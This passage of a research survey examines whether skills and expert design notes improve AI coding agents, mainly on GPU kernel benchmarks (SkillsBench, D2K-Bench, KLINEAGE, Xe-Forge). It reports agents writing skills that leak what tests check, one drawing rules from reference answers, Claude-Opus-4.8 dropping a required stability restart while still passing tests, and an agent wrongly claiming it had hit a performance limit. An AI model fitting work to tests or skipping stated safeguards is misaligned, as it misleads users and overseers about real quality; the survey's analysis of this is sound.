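These rules exclude crude leaks, but a skill can still reveal what the tests check. Li and colleagues studied the ten tasks with the largest gains, which averaged 67 points, to learn what makes a skill effective. Some of the skills for these tasks specified the exact file format, or a property of the algorithm, that the test checks.

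Whether this counts as leakage depends on where the requirement comes from. American hydrologists routinely use the log-Pearson method, so a test that requires it measures professional knowledge. In another of the ten tasks, the agent must export the parts of a 3D scene, and the test requires each part to belong to its nearest named group. If the instructions do not specify the grouping, a programmer could reasonably group the parts differently and fail, and a skill that supplies the rule may transfer little more than the test author's choice.

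The risk is greater with Skill∞, because its agent may read the tests and reference solutions of the practice tasks. For the 3D scene, the agent found the grouping rule in the program that generated the correct answers and wrote the rule into the skill. The pass rate on the test task rose from zero to five out of five. The skill would probably work on other scenes, but only where people want the parts grouped the same way.

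SkillsBench also contains one clear leak, in a skill that Claude Code wrote for itself. The task was to stop the elements of a web page from shifting while the page loads. The skill named the components at fault and listed every element that the test would check. Claude Code passed with this skill but failed with the curated one, which gave general advice.

Leakage is unlikely to explain the whole gain from curated skills, because many of them describe recognised professional methods. The benchmark cannot show how much of the gain comes from leakage, because it tests each skill only on the task it was submitted with. A fair check of the flood-risk skill would give agents data from other rivers and use tests written by a hydrologist who has never seen the skill.

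## Expert design notes for GPU kernels: D2K-Bench

The studies so far mostly measured whether an agent's work passed its tests. High-performance code must also be fast, and much of an expert's knowledge is about making it faster. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in October, tested whether agents write faster GPU kernels when they have notes on an expert's design but not the expert's code.

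All five models did better with the notes. Their average score rose from 1.46 to 1.95, compared with 2.33 for the experts' own code. The strongest model, GPT-6-Astra, beat the expert code without notes and improved further with them.

### Why GPU kernels are hard to make fast

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* attributes the difficulty of writing GPU kernels to dividing the work into parallel parts, managing memory, and fitting the code to particular hardware. A GPU can do thousands of calculations at once, but only with numbers that have reached the chip. Its main memory is large but comparatively slow, while the chip itself has small areas of fast shared memory and even faster registers, which hold the numbers a thread is working on. A badly organised kernel spends most of its time waiting for data.

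Suppose a kernel multiplies two matrices with n rows and n columns. Each entry of the result needs a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, or 2n numbers. If the kernel fetches these from main memory separately for each of the n² entries, it makes 2n³ reads. Amsel, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dion3*, describe the usual remedy, which is to divide the result into square tiles and give each tile to a group of threads. The group loads the rows and columns it needs into shared memory, does all the multiplications for its tile there, and writes the finished tile back. If a tile is t entries wide, each number loaded serves t entries, and the total falls to

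reads = 2n³ / t

With tiles 256 entries wide, the kernel reads main memory 256 times less often. But larger tiles take up more shared memory and registers, and there are fewer tiles to distribute, so part of the GPU may be idle. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that scores pages of text for relevance. A tile size of 16 cut its time on medium-sized inputs from 6.8 to 4.9 microseconds, but 32 was too large. The next step picks the best pages. On the largest input, it ran as a single group of threads, which left almost the whole GPU idle, and it took 55% of the time.

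A kernel can also load the next piece of data while it calculates with the current one, which programmers call pipelining. If loading a piece takes 3 microseconds and the calculation takes 4, ten pieces take 70 microseconds without overlap and 43 with it. Some kernels also have certain threads only move data while others only calculate. The threads then need careful synchronisation, because a thread that reads a buffer too early will calculate with the wrong numbers.

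The best settings depend on the sizes of the matrices. *DMuon* (2026) describes a system that processes many matrices while training a language model. Small matrices ran up to three times as fast per matrix when the kernel handled 16 at once, because a single small matrix could not use the whole GPU. Large matrices gained little. An expert can explain this effect in writing, but finding the right settings for a new size usually requires measurement.

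### Tasks and notes

D2K-Bench has 26 tasks, each with at least two sets of input sizes, for a total of 85 workloads. The tasks cover common steps in training and running language models, such as attention, compressing numbers into fewer bits, and sending each word to the right part of a model. They come from widely used software, such as vLLM and FlashAttention, for which experts have already written fast kernels.

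The agent receives a task description, a slow but correct reference program, the workloads and an empty function to fill in. It must write its own kernels in Triton, a language for GPU programming, and may not call an existing solution. It can compile, test and profile its code on an NVIDIA B200 GPU for up to 350 turns of the usual agent loop. The evaluator then picks the agent's fastest submission that is correct on every workload.

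Each model attempted each task once with the notes and once without, using the same tools, hardware and number of turns. This comparison is close to the definition of transfer used here, but with only one attempt per condition, the result for any one task is uncertain.

The notes have three levels:

- **Algorithm:** how to change the mathematics so that there is less to calculate or move, and why the result stays correct.
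- **Dataflow:** where the kernel should produce, store and use each value, and when it can discard it.
- **Low-level execution:** how to carry out the design on a GPU, for example by overlapping data transfer with calculation.

Li and colleagues derived the notes from the expert code and its documentation. They withheld the code itself and left out tuning values such as tile sizes. The notes explain how the levels depend on each other and which half-finished versions of the design would be wrong. These explanations make the notes very different from ordinary instruction files, which mostly give no reasons.

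### The Muon example

One task comes from Muon, a method for training language models. At each training step, Muon starts with a matrix of proposed adjustments to the model's weights. This matrix is usually much stronger in some directions than in others, as measured by its singular values. Muon keeps the directions but brings all the singular values close to 1, so that a few directions don't dominate the adjustment.

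Calculating this exactly is expensive, so Muon approximates it in five steps. Let X₀ be the matrix after scaling. For each step k from 0 to 4, the reference program calculates

Rₖ = XₖXₖᵀ

Xₖ₊₁ = (aₖI + bₖRₖ + cₖRₖ²)Xₖ

where Xₖᵀ is Xₖ with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix, and aₖ, bₖ and cₖ are fixed numbers. In one workload, X has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns. R, known as the Gram matrix, has only 4,096 of each. The reference program nevertheless uses the large matrix twice in every step, first to calculate R and then to calculate the new X.

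The notes on the algorithm show how to avoid this. If Pₖ stands for the expression in brackets, each step is Xₖ₊₁ = PₖXₖ. The first step gives X₁ = P₀X₀ and the second gives X₂ = P₁P₀X₀. After step j, the result is

Xⱼ₊₁ = Pⱼ…P₁P₀X₀ = QX₀

where Q is the product of all the P matrices so far. The kernel can therefore build up Q, which is small, and multiply it by the large X₀ once at the end. It needs Rₖ to calculate each Pₖ, but it can get the next R without the next X:

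Rₖ₊₁ = Xₖ₊₁Xₖ₊₁ᵀ = (PₖXₖ)(PₖXₖ)ᵀ = Pₖ(XₖXₖᵀ)Pₖᵀ = PₖRₖPₖᵀ

In exact arithmetic, both methods give the same answer, and the eigenvalues of R cannot be negative because they are the squares of the singular values of X. But a GPU stores these matrices as 16-bit numbers for speed, and rounding can push a very small eigenvalue just below zero. The five steps are designed to make small positive eigenvalues grow until they are near 1. A negative eigenvalue instead moves further below zero at every step, without limit.

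The notes therefore require a restart after the first two steps. The kernel applies Q to X, rounds the result, computes a new R from it and starts a new Q. The restart adds two multiplications with the large matrix.

Amsel and colleagues, who developed this method, counted the arithmetic operations for a matrix with n rows and αn columns. The last column applies their formulas to the workload above, where α is about 2.69:

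| Method | Operations, in multiples of n³ | For 4,096 × 11,008 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program | 20α + 10 | 63.8 |
| The same, with half of each symmetric product | 15α + 5 | 45.3 |
| Small matrices, with restart | 6α + 14 | 30.1 |
| Small matrices, without restart | 3α + 17 | 25.1 |

For a square matrix, α is 1 and the last three methods all need 20n³ operations, so the new method saves no operations and Amsel and colleagues switch back to the standard one. The next section discusses applicability conditions like this one.

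The dataflow notes contain storage rules based on the algebra. X stays unchanged between restarts, while R and Q change. At the restart, the kernel must discard the old R and Q because the new ones must come from the rounded X. The notes also include a warning against calculating the Gram matrix along the longer side, which would give it 11,008 rows and columns.

The low-level notes use the symmetry of R, whose upper right half mirrors its lower left. The kernel calculates only the tiles in one half and writes each tile to both places while it is still in fast storage. For large matrices, Amsel and colleagues' version of this trick was about twice as fast as NVIDIA's standard library. *DMuon-2* (2026) reports that the trick is not faster for every shape, so its software times both options and keeps the faster one. An agent with a GPU can do the same, which is a good reason to leave such choices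 out of the notes.

### The missing restart

Claude-Opus-4.8 first attempted the Muon task without notes. Its kernel calculated only half of each symmetric product but updated the large matrix in all five steps. With the notes, the model wrote a kernel that built up Q from the small matrices and used the large one only at the beginning and end. The first kernel was 7.22 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline, and the second was 11.95 times as fast.

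The second kernel was thus 1.66 times as fast as the first. By the formulas above, the first needed about 1.8 times as many operations, so the change in the algorithm can account for the whole gain. The method was public by then, in *Gram Newton-Schulz* (2026), a report dated 25 April in Princeton University's archive. The model may have seen the method in training, but used it only when it had the notes.

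However, Claude left out the restart. Its kernel still passed the correctness tests on all three workloads, and it was probably faster without the restart, which would have added about 20% to the arithmetic.

In real use, this could be a serious mistake. An earlier blog post on the method, also called *Gram Newton-Schulz*, describes training a language model without the restart. The model's error jumped repeatedly, and the method's output eventually filled with infinite values.

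The benchmark's tests probably missed the problem because they use random matrices. In a random matrix of this shape, the smallest singular value is about a quarter of the largest, so rounding is unlikely to make an eigenvalue negative. Matrices from real training can have far smaller singular values. A single test matrix with some singular values close to zero might have exposed the problem.

Claude left out the restart even though the notes said it was required and explained why. It may have overlooked the instruction, or tried the kernel without the restart and found that it passed. Either way, it used the expert's knowledge that improved its score but omitted the restart, which protects the user.

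### Results for five models

The score compares each kernel's running time with a baseline, which is the first correct solution that another model, Claude Fable 5, wrote without notes. For one task, the score is

task score = geometric mean of (baseline time / kernel time) over its workloads

or 0.5 if the agent has no correct solution. The model's overall score is the geometric mean of its 26 task scores, which is the 26th root of their product. A score of 2 means that the kernels are typically twice as fast as the baseline. With a geometric mean, a task where the kernel is twice as fast and one where it is half as fast cancel out.

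| Model | Correct, no notes | Correct, with notes | Score, no notes | Score, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 26 | 26 | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 26 | 26 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 26 | 26 | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 25 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi-K3 | 22 | 25 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| Overall | 121 of 130 | 128 of 130 | 1.46 | 1.95 |

The first three models solved every task in both conditions, so their scores depend only on speed. Together, their kernels went from 1.69 to 2.49 times the baseline speed, a gain of 47%. This is the study's clearest evidence that written notes can make an agent's code faster.

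The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 mix speed with correctness. GLM-5.3 solved four more tasks with the notes. Suppose those four tasks rose from the penalty of 0.5 to exactly 1.0, the speed of the baseline. Each task score would double, and the overall score would be multiplied by

2^(4/26) ≈ 1.11

even if every other kernel ran at the same speed as before. GLM-5.3's score rose by a factor of 1.14, so better correctness may explain most of its gain. For Kimi-K3, with three more correct tasks, the same calculation gives 1.08 out of a total factor of 1.19.

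The notes apparently led GLM-5.3 to write some very fast kernels and some slow ones. The number of tasks on which its kernel was more than twice as fast as the baseline rose from five to nine, but the number on which it beat the baseline at all fell from 17 to 16.

The models in the middle of the range gained most from the notes. Claude-Opus-4.8's score rose by 67% and GPT-5.6-Sol's by 53%, compared with 24% for GPT-6-Astra. A strong model presumably knows more of the design already, and a weak one may be unable to carry it out, but five models are too few to establish this pattern.

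### Faster than the experts

With expert design notes, GPT-6-Astra's kernels were 43% faster than the expert code, up from about 15% without the notes. Claude-Opus-4.8's kernels went from 59% to 99% of the expert code's speed, and GPT-5.6-Sol's went from 56% to 86%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts. Li and colleagues use one expert program for all of a task's workloads, while the agents knew the exact sizes in advance and, in the Muon task for instance, were allowed to write a separate kernel for each size. The experts also wrote their code for production, where it may have to handle sizes and situations that the benchmark leaves out. An expert with the same task and 350 attempts might well do better than 2.33.

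Surprisingly, the experts' notes helped GPT-6-Astra even though its code was already faster overall than the code the notes came from. With the notes, the number of tasks on which it was more than twice as fast as the baseline rose from 15 to 19. This is probably because the experts were ahead on some tasks and GPT-6-Astra on others, or because each had good ideas that the other lacked. The agent could then combine the experts' algorithm with its own tuning.

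The notes also made the agents' work more expensive. For Claude-Opus-4.8, the estimated cost of all 26 tasks rose from $632 to $820, or about $7 more per task. Almost all of the increase came from rereading stored text in longer sessions, and the model wrote only 2.4% more text. For a kernel that runs on many GPUs, $7 is trivial. Having an expert write the notes would cost much more, but the study doesn't estimate that cost.

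### What each level adds

To measure the effect of each level of notes, Li and colleagues ran the three strongest models with no notes, then added the algorithm, dataflow, and low-level notes one level at a time. Each addition improved every model's performance. On average, the algorithm notes brought the largest gain. They accounted for most of GPT-6-Astra's improvement, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Opus-4.8 gained more from the low-level notes than from the dataflow notes.

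This fits the Muon case, in which the algorithm notes contained the idea that Claude had missed. The low-level result is more surprising, because models are trained on a lot of text about GPUs and can test small changes themselves. Perhaps knowing which technique to try for a particular kernel saves many failed attempts. Li and colleagues always added the levels in the same order, so the experiment can't show how much the low-level notes would help on their own. It also can't show whether dataflow notes seem less useful only because a good model can work out the dataflow from the algorithm.

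### Plans and code

Running time doesn't show whether an agent used the expert's design. Li and colleagues therefore had another language model, Qwen3.8-Max, compare the agents' code with the expert's notes and code. It gave each kernel a score from 0 to 100 at each of the three levels, without seeing the running times, and had to quote the lines that supported its judgement. In a separate run, each agent wrote a plan for each task without notes or a GPU, and Qwen scored those too:

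| Model | Plan | Code, no notes | Code, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 73 | 68 | 79 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 67 | 63 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72 | 62 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 45 | 65 |
| Kimi-K3 | 63 | 49 | 64 |
| Average | 67 | 57 | 70 |

GPT-5.6-Sol's plans were almost as good as GPT-6-Astra's, but without notes its kernels ran at about half the speed. If the scores are right, the two models differ mostly in how well they carry out a plan. This supports Khatri's view that agents often fail because they lack implementation skill. But the large gains from the notes show that better plans also matter, even for models that can already write working kernels.

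On this scale, 75 means an implementation has all the main properties, and 50 means it lacks at least one. The average of 70 with notes therefore means that important parts of the designs were often missing. In the Muon case, Claude's kernel with notes scored 73. It lost points on the algorithm because it omitted the restart, and on dataflow because it never rebuilt R from the rounded X. Its kernel without notes scored 52, mainly because it wrote a new version of the large matrix in every step.

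Claude's plan for that task scored only 39. It kept all five large updates, and its estimate of the computation required was also wrong. Claude counted a multiplication that the reference program doesn't perform and used a row-to-column ratio of 0.26, when the true ratios were 0.37 to 0.39.

The judge's scores should be read more cautiously than the running times. Incorrect kernels count as zero, so solving more tasks raises the average even if the designs are no better. For GLM-5.3, this could account for about half of the 20-point rise. The judge also compares each kernel with the expert's design. It was told to give full credit to equally good alternatives, but an agent that has read the expert's notes will naturally write code closer to that design. A higher score may partly show that the agent followed the notes, which is not in itself evidence of transfer. GPT-6-Astra's guided kernels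 scored only 79 although they were much faster than the expert code, so the score evidently doesn't measure how good a kernel is overall.

### Help from experts during the work

Shui and colleagues also compared agents with and without expert help, in a contest to speed up kernels from FlashInfer, a library for running language models. In the assisted version, Codex and Claude Code wrote the kernels. The human team supplied written skills, good reference code and tools for measuring performance. When the agents got stuck, people suggested new directions, switched to a different model or changed the programming language. In the autonomous version, a system called LoongFlow searched for fast kernels by itself. The speeds are relative to FlashInfer's own kernels:

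| Kernel | Assisted | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 29.68 | 14.54 |
| Selecting pages for attention | 18.05 | 3.81 |
| Gated Delta Net, reading the prompt | 13.70 | 1.03 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.62 | 0.27 |
| Gated Delta Net, writing the answer | 1.12 | 0.83 |

The assisted kernels were between 1.35 and 13.25 times as fast as the autonomous ones. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) cites this contest as evidence that models make progress when someone outside gives them a hypothesis to test. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the assisted and autonomous kernels were produced with different agent systems as well as different amounts of help. The autonomous system also evaluated only 10 to 40 rounds of candidates per kernel. D2K-Bench is a much better test of written notes because it changed only the notes.

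The contest does show a kind of help that D2K-Bench leaves out. Shui and colleagues could see where an agent was stuck and help with that problem, much as an expert could when the laser builders phoned after a failed attempt. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents wrote all the GPU code and clearly beat FlashInfer's kernels, but here too people had to redirect them when they stalled or drew the wrong general conclusion. An expert who only writes notes in advance cannot do this. A fair comparison would give one agent an expert's notes at the start and let another ask that expert questions, with the same model and number of turns for both.

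Shui and colleagues also found that a fast kernel can hide a rare error. Their page-selection kernel passed the usual three tests with random inputs on every workload. When they later ran 200 tests on one suspicious workload, it failed three. If a kernel fails with probability p on each test, the chance that n tests all miss the fault is

chance of missing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1.5%, three tests miss the fault about 96% of the time, and 100 tests miss it 22% of the time. The errors occurred when two pages had almost the same score, so a tiny rounding difference changed which one the kernel selected. Someone who knows this can write a test with nearly equal scores instead of waiting for one to come up by chance. The same is true of the Muon kernel, where an expert's notes might be more valuable for choosing tests than for making the code faster.

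### Notes for one kernel

Each set of notes in D2K-Bench describes a known solution to the agent's task. This raises the same concern as the SkillsBench skills, which could reveal what the tests check. The problem is smaller here because a faster running time doesn't depend on guessing an arbitrary file format, and the agents had to write and tune the code themselves. The results show that agents can rebuild a design from a detailed description, but not that the same notes would help with a different kernel.

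An AGENTS.md for a whole project usually has to be more general. It might explain how to reduce memory traffic or when to overlap data transfer with computation, and leave the agent to work out how to apply this to each kernel. *EGG* (2026) describes a system closer to this approach, which guides the agent through the stages that experts follow, first structuring the algorithm and then tuning it for the hardware, without separate notes for each task.

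D2K-Bench could test the difference with two more conditions. In one, agents would receive general advice of about the same length as the notes. If this advice produced much of the same gain, the details of the expert's design would matter less than they seem to. In the other, agents would receive the notes for a related task, such as a different kind of attention. If those notes improved their results, that would be stronger evidence that the agents had learned something they could apply to other tasks.

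Notes this specific have limited practical use if the expert's kernel already exists, because the developer can run it. They would be more useful for porting the kernel to a new GPU or a different programming language. The algorithm notes for Muon should still apply almost unchanged after a port, but the low-level notes may not. Li and colleagues tested only Triton kernels on the B200, so their results don't show how well either kind of note transfers.

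## Learning from experts' code: when an optimisation applies

The shortcut for the Muon kernel is worth using only when the matrix is not square, which can be shown by counting operations. Few optimisations have such a simple test. More often, the expert's finished code contains the technique but does not show when it helps.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KLINEAGE*, argue that agents mainly lack this knowledge of when to use an optimisation. For example, a model can easily suggest loading several numbers at once, but this works only if the data start at a suitable memory address and the code handles any numbers left over at the end. An agent that ignores such conditions gets a compile error, a wrong answer or a slower kernel. Examples alone may not help. According to Zhang and colleagues, the KernelBench researchers found that showing models examples of optimisations could make them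 attempt bolder changes, but more of their kernels then failed to run.

The KLINEAGE system recovers the conditions under which an optimisation applies by taking expert kernels apart. Its notes also helped agents with kernels that the experts' code did not cover, although the experiments don't show how much of the benefit came from the conditions.

### Taking a kernel apart

An agent that uses its own attempts to learn when optimisations apply, as in the next section, learns only about those it manages to find. KLINEAGE instead starts with code that is already fast, including a kernel for Gated Delta Net, an alternative to attention in some language models.

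Part of this kernel calculates running totals along a text, separately for each of several parallel channels called heads. The input lists the values of all heads for the first position, then all heads for the second, and so on, so the values that belong to one total are not next to each other. The expert kernel loads a chunk into shared memory, rearranges it so that each head's values are side by side, and only then adds them up. KLINEAGE turns this rearrangement into a reusable note as follows:

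1. A language model removes the rearrangement from the kernel. The system compiles, tests and times the simpler version, and keeps it only if it still works. This part of the kernel now takes 0.034 milliseconds instead of 0.012.
2. The model writes an edit that adds the rearrangement back. The system tests this edit as well, because reversing a change line by line may produce code that doesn't compile.
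3. The model compares the edit with similar ones and writes a skill card, which describes the optimisation and its conditions. Simplifications that failed in the first step provide evidence of what can go wrong.
4. An agent that has only the card must apply it to a simplified kernel and reproduce the effect. In this case, the kernel became 2.9 times as fast.
5. For a new task, the system looks for cards that match the type of calculation, the programming language, the chip or the optimisations already in place.

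The system repeats the first two steps until little is left to remove. The result is a path from a simple kernel K₀ to the expert's kernel Kₙ, which Zhang and colleagues call a lineage:

L = (K₀, τ₁, K₁, …, τₙ, Kₙ)

Each τ is a tested edit that adds one optimisation. The expert may well have written the code in a different order.

A card has nine fields. For the rearrangement they might look like this (the wording and the risk are invented, but the measurements are from the paper):

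| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent | Put the values of each running total side by side before adding them |
| Anchor: where in the code | The loop that calculates the totals |
| Carrier: a sketch of the code | Load a chunk, swap its rows and columns in shared memory, then add |
| Precondition | The values of one total are spread out in memory |
| Effect | 0.034 ms falls to 0.012 ms |
| Evidence | The kernel before and after the edit |
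| Risk | A thread that starts adding too early reads values that are not there yet |
| Scope | Gated Delta Net, on the chip and in the language of the trial |
| Verification log | One successful trial, 2.9 times as fast |

Some preconditions concern the state of the code rather than the data. In another part of the same kernel, the largest gain, a factor of 194, came from doing the work as matrix multiplications instead of one word at a time. A data layout designed for the GPU's matrix circuits mattered only after that change. An agent that tried the layout first would see little benefit and might reject it.

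The system tests techniques more thoroughly than the conditions for using them. One successful trial in a recommended case is enough to admit a card. Nobody checks whether the optimisation also works in cases where it is discouraged, or fails in other cases where it is allowed. The recorded effects also need careful interpretation. The card for loading several numbers at once lists a speedup of 3.9 times, but Zhang and colleagues write that this technique contributed little to the running totals. Presumably the two statements refer to different starting points.

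### Results on old and new kernels

Zhang and colleagues took apart five expert kernels on each of two NVIDIA GPUs. On the H100, 52 of 72 cards passed the trial, and on the RTX PRO 6000, 36 of 45 did. Creating the cards cost $131 for the H100 and $92 for the RTX PRO 6000. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 then used them to write kernels for the same five operations, with a budget of $10 each.

The resulting kernels were on average 1.12 times as fast as the standard expert libraries. They were faster for convolution, Gated Delta Net and selecting the largest values in a list, and about as fast for matrix multiplication and attention. Of two earlier agent systems, AdaExplore reached 0.25 times the speed of the libraries and failed to produce a correct kernel in four of the ten cases, while AccelOpt reached 0.54 times and failed in two. However, both started each task with an empty memory, while KLINEAGE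 had cards made from expert solutions to the same problems.

A more useful comparison would give the other agent the expert kernels as source code. The current version of the paper reports such a test. The table shows how many times longer the kernels took with source code than with cards:

| Operation | H100 | RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Convolution | 14.5 | 5.8 |
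| Attention | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Gated Delta Net | 105.2 | 37.4 |
| Selecting the largest values | 1.5 | 1.1 |

For Gated Delta Net, the agent without cards rearranged the data for the running totals but left out the steps that follow, which are using the H100's fast matrix instructions and pipelining. So the gain from the cards probably came entirely from the other cards, not the one for the rearrangement.

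It is surprising that an agent that could read a fast kernel would write one that takes 105 times as long. An earlier version of the paper contains the same ten timings but attributes them to an agent without the contents of the cards, and does not mention source code. Both descriptions could be correct if the agent had the source code. If it didn't, the table shows only that cards are better than no help.

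The tests on new operations are stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave Codex, running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, five operations that had not contributed any cards. The kernels it wrote for the H100 were 1.73 times as fast when it had the cards as when it had the experts' source code. On the Ascend 910B, a Huawei chip with its own set of expert kernels and cards, the kernels written with cards were 1.41 times as fast. On 100 KernelBench problems, the cards raised the mean speedup over PyTorch's compiler from 1.05 to 1.32 on NVIDIA hardware. On a version of the problems for Ascend, they raised the mean speedup over ordinary PyTorch from 0.63 to 2.09. The larger improvement on Ascend may reflect how little Ascend code there is in models' training data.

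Here, unlike in D2K-Bench, knowledge from one set of kernels improved the agent's work on others. It also carried over to another programming language. When the agent wrote the original five operations in TileLang without seeing any expert TileLang code, its kernels were 1.06 times as fast as the standard libraries.

But these results don't establish that the conditions were what the agent lacked. A card also contains a code sketch, and the system selects a few relevant cards instead of making the agent read several long kernels. Repeating the tests with only the preconditions and risks removed from each card would show how much those two parts matter.

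### Constraints, patterns and examples for Intel GPUs

Experts can also write the conditions down themselves. At Intel, Spoczynski, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *Xe-Forge*, did so for a system that takes a working Triton kernel and makes it faster on Intel GPUs. Its knowledge base has 84 entries and contains three kinds of material:

- Constraints are rules the model must not break, each with wrong and correct code. One requires certain memory offsets to be 64-bit numbers, because smaller ones overflow when the data are large.
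- Patterns show code before and after an optimisation, with a reason, an expected speedup and a list of cases where it applies. For example, changing the order of the tiles can let neighbouring tiles share data in fast memory, but only if there is more than one row of tiles.
- Nine pairs of complete kernels show the same program before and after optimisation.

The system works through up to nine stages, from changing the algorithm to tuning for the chip. At each stage, the model receives the critical constraints and only that stage's patterns and examples. When choosing a number format, for instance, it receives no advice about tile sizes. This keeps the text short, as a skill does, but the harness chooses the text, so the model can't fail to open it. The system then compiles, tests and times each attempt, and reports any problem to the model.

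With GPT-5.4, the system's kernels for 97 KernelBench problems were on average 1.17 times as fast as PyTorch, and 67% of them were faster. Some were slower, mostly in types of convolution limited by memory speed. The system's attention kernel was 2 to 13.3 times as fast as the unoptimised version in all 16 configurations.

Nine kernels were more than five times as fast as the best alternative, and one was 82 times as fast. Spoczynski and colleagues attribute these gains to merging operations and reducing the amount of calculation. One of their examples concerns a program that multiplies two matrices and then adds up each row of the result:

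row sums of XWᵀ = X × (sum of the rows of W)

The right-hand side replaces a large matrix multiplication with a multiplication by a single vector, which takes much less computation. This helps on any chip, so such gains provide little evidence about the value of Intel's hardware knowledge.

Spoczynski and colleagues conclude that structured knowledge and testing on real hardware matter more than a larger model. Their experiments don't test this, because they used only one model and always ran it with the knowledge base. Their explanation is still plausible. They report that models without the constraints fall back on settings common for NVIDIA GPUs, such as 8 warps (groups of threads that run together), while Intel's GPUs usually do best with 32.

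### Reference kernels for an unfamiliar language

In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave their agent a much larger collection of code. They first built a benchmark from 30 operations recorded on Alibaba's production systems. Agents had to write the kernels in FlyDSL, an AMD language almost absent from models' training data. The best of six models reached only 10.7% of the speed the hardware allows, with each operation weighted by its share of production time. Several models often called existing PyTorch functions instead of writing FlyDSL.

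To improve on this, Yang and colleagues built an agent with 298 files of reference kernels and 244 documents on optimisation patterns, known pitfalls, hardware figures and ways to convert code between languages. The agent runs a profiler to find where a kernel loses time and looks up the problem in this collection. It then makes one kind of change, such as a new tile size, and measures again. If the agent has no more changes to try, a fresh agent takes over the code with only some of the notes on earlier attempts.

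They tested it on three operations with two models. The table gives the speed of the kernels relative to the ones in production:

| Operation | Qwen3.7-Max alone | With the system | Opus 4.7 alone | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated Delta Net | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.04 | 1.31 |
| Attention, reading a long text | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.78 | 1.17 |
| Attention, writing the answer | 0.10 | 1.06 | 0.71 | 1.27 |

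All six kernels written with the system beat the production code. But each figure comes from a single timed run at one input size, and the production kernels have to handle other sizes too. "Alone" also means a single prompt without the profiling loop, so the comparison changed the knowledge, the measurements and the working method at once.

The agent's records partly show what the reference code contributed. For Gated Delta Net, both models alone fell back entirely on PyTorch, and Qwen's program took about 2.8 milliseconds, compared with 0.095 for the production kernel. With the system, the agent found a FlyDSL kernel for the same operation in the collection, along with notes on data layout and mistakes to avoid. It adapted the kernel, tried different tile sizes and reached 0.079 milliseconds. The model could see from the existing kernel how to write the operation in FlyDSL, which might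 not have been clear from prose. But an expert had already solved most of the problem. The benchmark hides the origin of each operation so that agents can't look up the answer, and here the collection contained something close to it.

### What code adds to prose

None of these three systems was tested both with and without example code while the explanations stayed the same. Evidence from other work is mixed. In D2K-Bench, notes without code were enough to make agents' kernels faster. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, an agent with far more reference material in its prompt gained nothing from it.

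*Ask, Don't Equip* reports one benefit of an expert kernel. When the agent claimed to have reached the limit, the expert kernel's running time showed that it had not, and a question about the gap led the agent to continue. The agent doesn't need to see the code for this, only the best known time or an estimate of what the hardware can do. No one has yet run a controlled comparison of agents given reference material and agents given questions.

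*ForgeKernel* (2026) describes a system with a shared collection of notes on how hardware behaves. Four runs without these notes produced kernels that were 0.3% and 6.2% better than the expert reference, and 3.8% and 16.4% worse. Each figure comes from one run, but an agent can evidently get close to expert speed on some kernels without the notes. *MaxKernel* (2026) gives its agent for Google's TPU chips manuals and performance guides but deliberately leaves out hand-tuned kernels, to test which optimisations agents can discover without them. Repeating the runs with those kernels included would directly measure what example code contributes.

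Example code probably helps most when the agent doesn't know how to express an idea in the required language, as with FlyDSL. When it knows the language well, a description of the design may be enough. The KLINEAGE results on new operations suggest that short code sketches with conditions are more useful than complete source code, at least when that code solves a different problem.

### How examples can mislead

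An agent that copies code can copy details that don't belong in its own program. Many kernels, for instance, divide a number x by the typical size of its neighbours. If m is the average of the squared values, two common ways to do this are

x / √(m + ε) and x / (√m + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose ε is 10⁻⁶. If m is 1, the results differ by less than one part in a million. If m is also 10⁻⁶, the second result is about 41% larger than the first. An agent that copies the wrong version from an expert's kernel will probably pass a test with ordinary random numbers, and the error will appear only when the inputs are very small.

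Copying less of the code reduces this risk, but only up to a point. Zhang and colleagues observe that a card is hard to reuse if it stays too close to one kernel, but if it is too general, the agent learns the name of an optimisation and not what to change.

Examples can also lead a model to use settings meant for other hardware. Models have in effect learned from a vast number of NVIDIA examples, which would explain why they choose 8 warps on an Intel GPU. KLINEAGE keeps a separate set of cards for each chip and matches cards to tasks by the conditions under which the cards passed a trial, not by where the model expected them to work. The instructions for Yang's agent, Alibaba's *gpu-kernel-optimizer*, forbid it to infer hardware figures from similar products. The agent must take every figure from the knowledge base and cite the file and line, or write "UNKNOWN" if it can't find one. Developers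 could apply the same idea in an AGENTS.md by recording the chip and input sizes for which they measured each tuning value.

Even on the right chip, a good design may not suit the task. The production kernel for reading long texts in Yang's test has to handle many different lengths. On the size tested, a single text of 65,556 tokens with an awkward data width of 72, it reached only about 36% of the hardware's limit. The agent's kernels for that exact size reached 40% and 42%. An agent that copied the production design would have kept the overhead of flexibility it didn't need. The agent's kernel would in turn be a poor example for a general-purpose library, which does need that flexibility.

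The same problem could arise in the message-passing program described earlier. An agent that sees `BufferPool` throughout `src/dispatch/` may also use it in the start-up code, where a pool only adds complexity. A comment beside the pool explaining that it avoids delays while messages are arriving would give the agent a reason not to use it there.

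## Notes that agents write for other agents: MetaKernelBench

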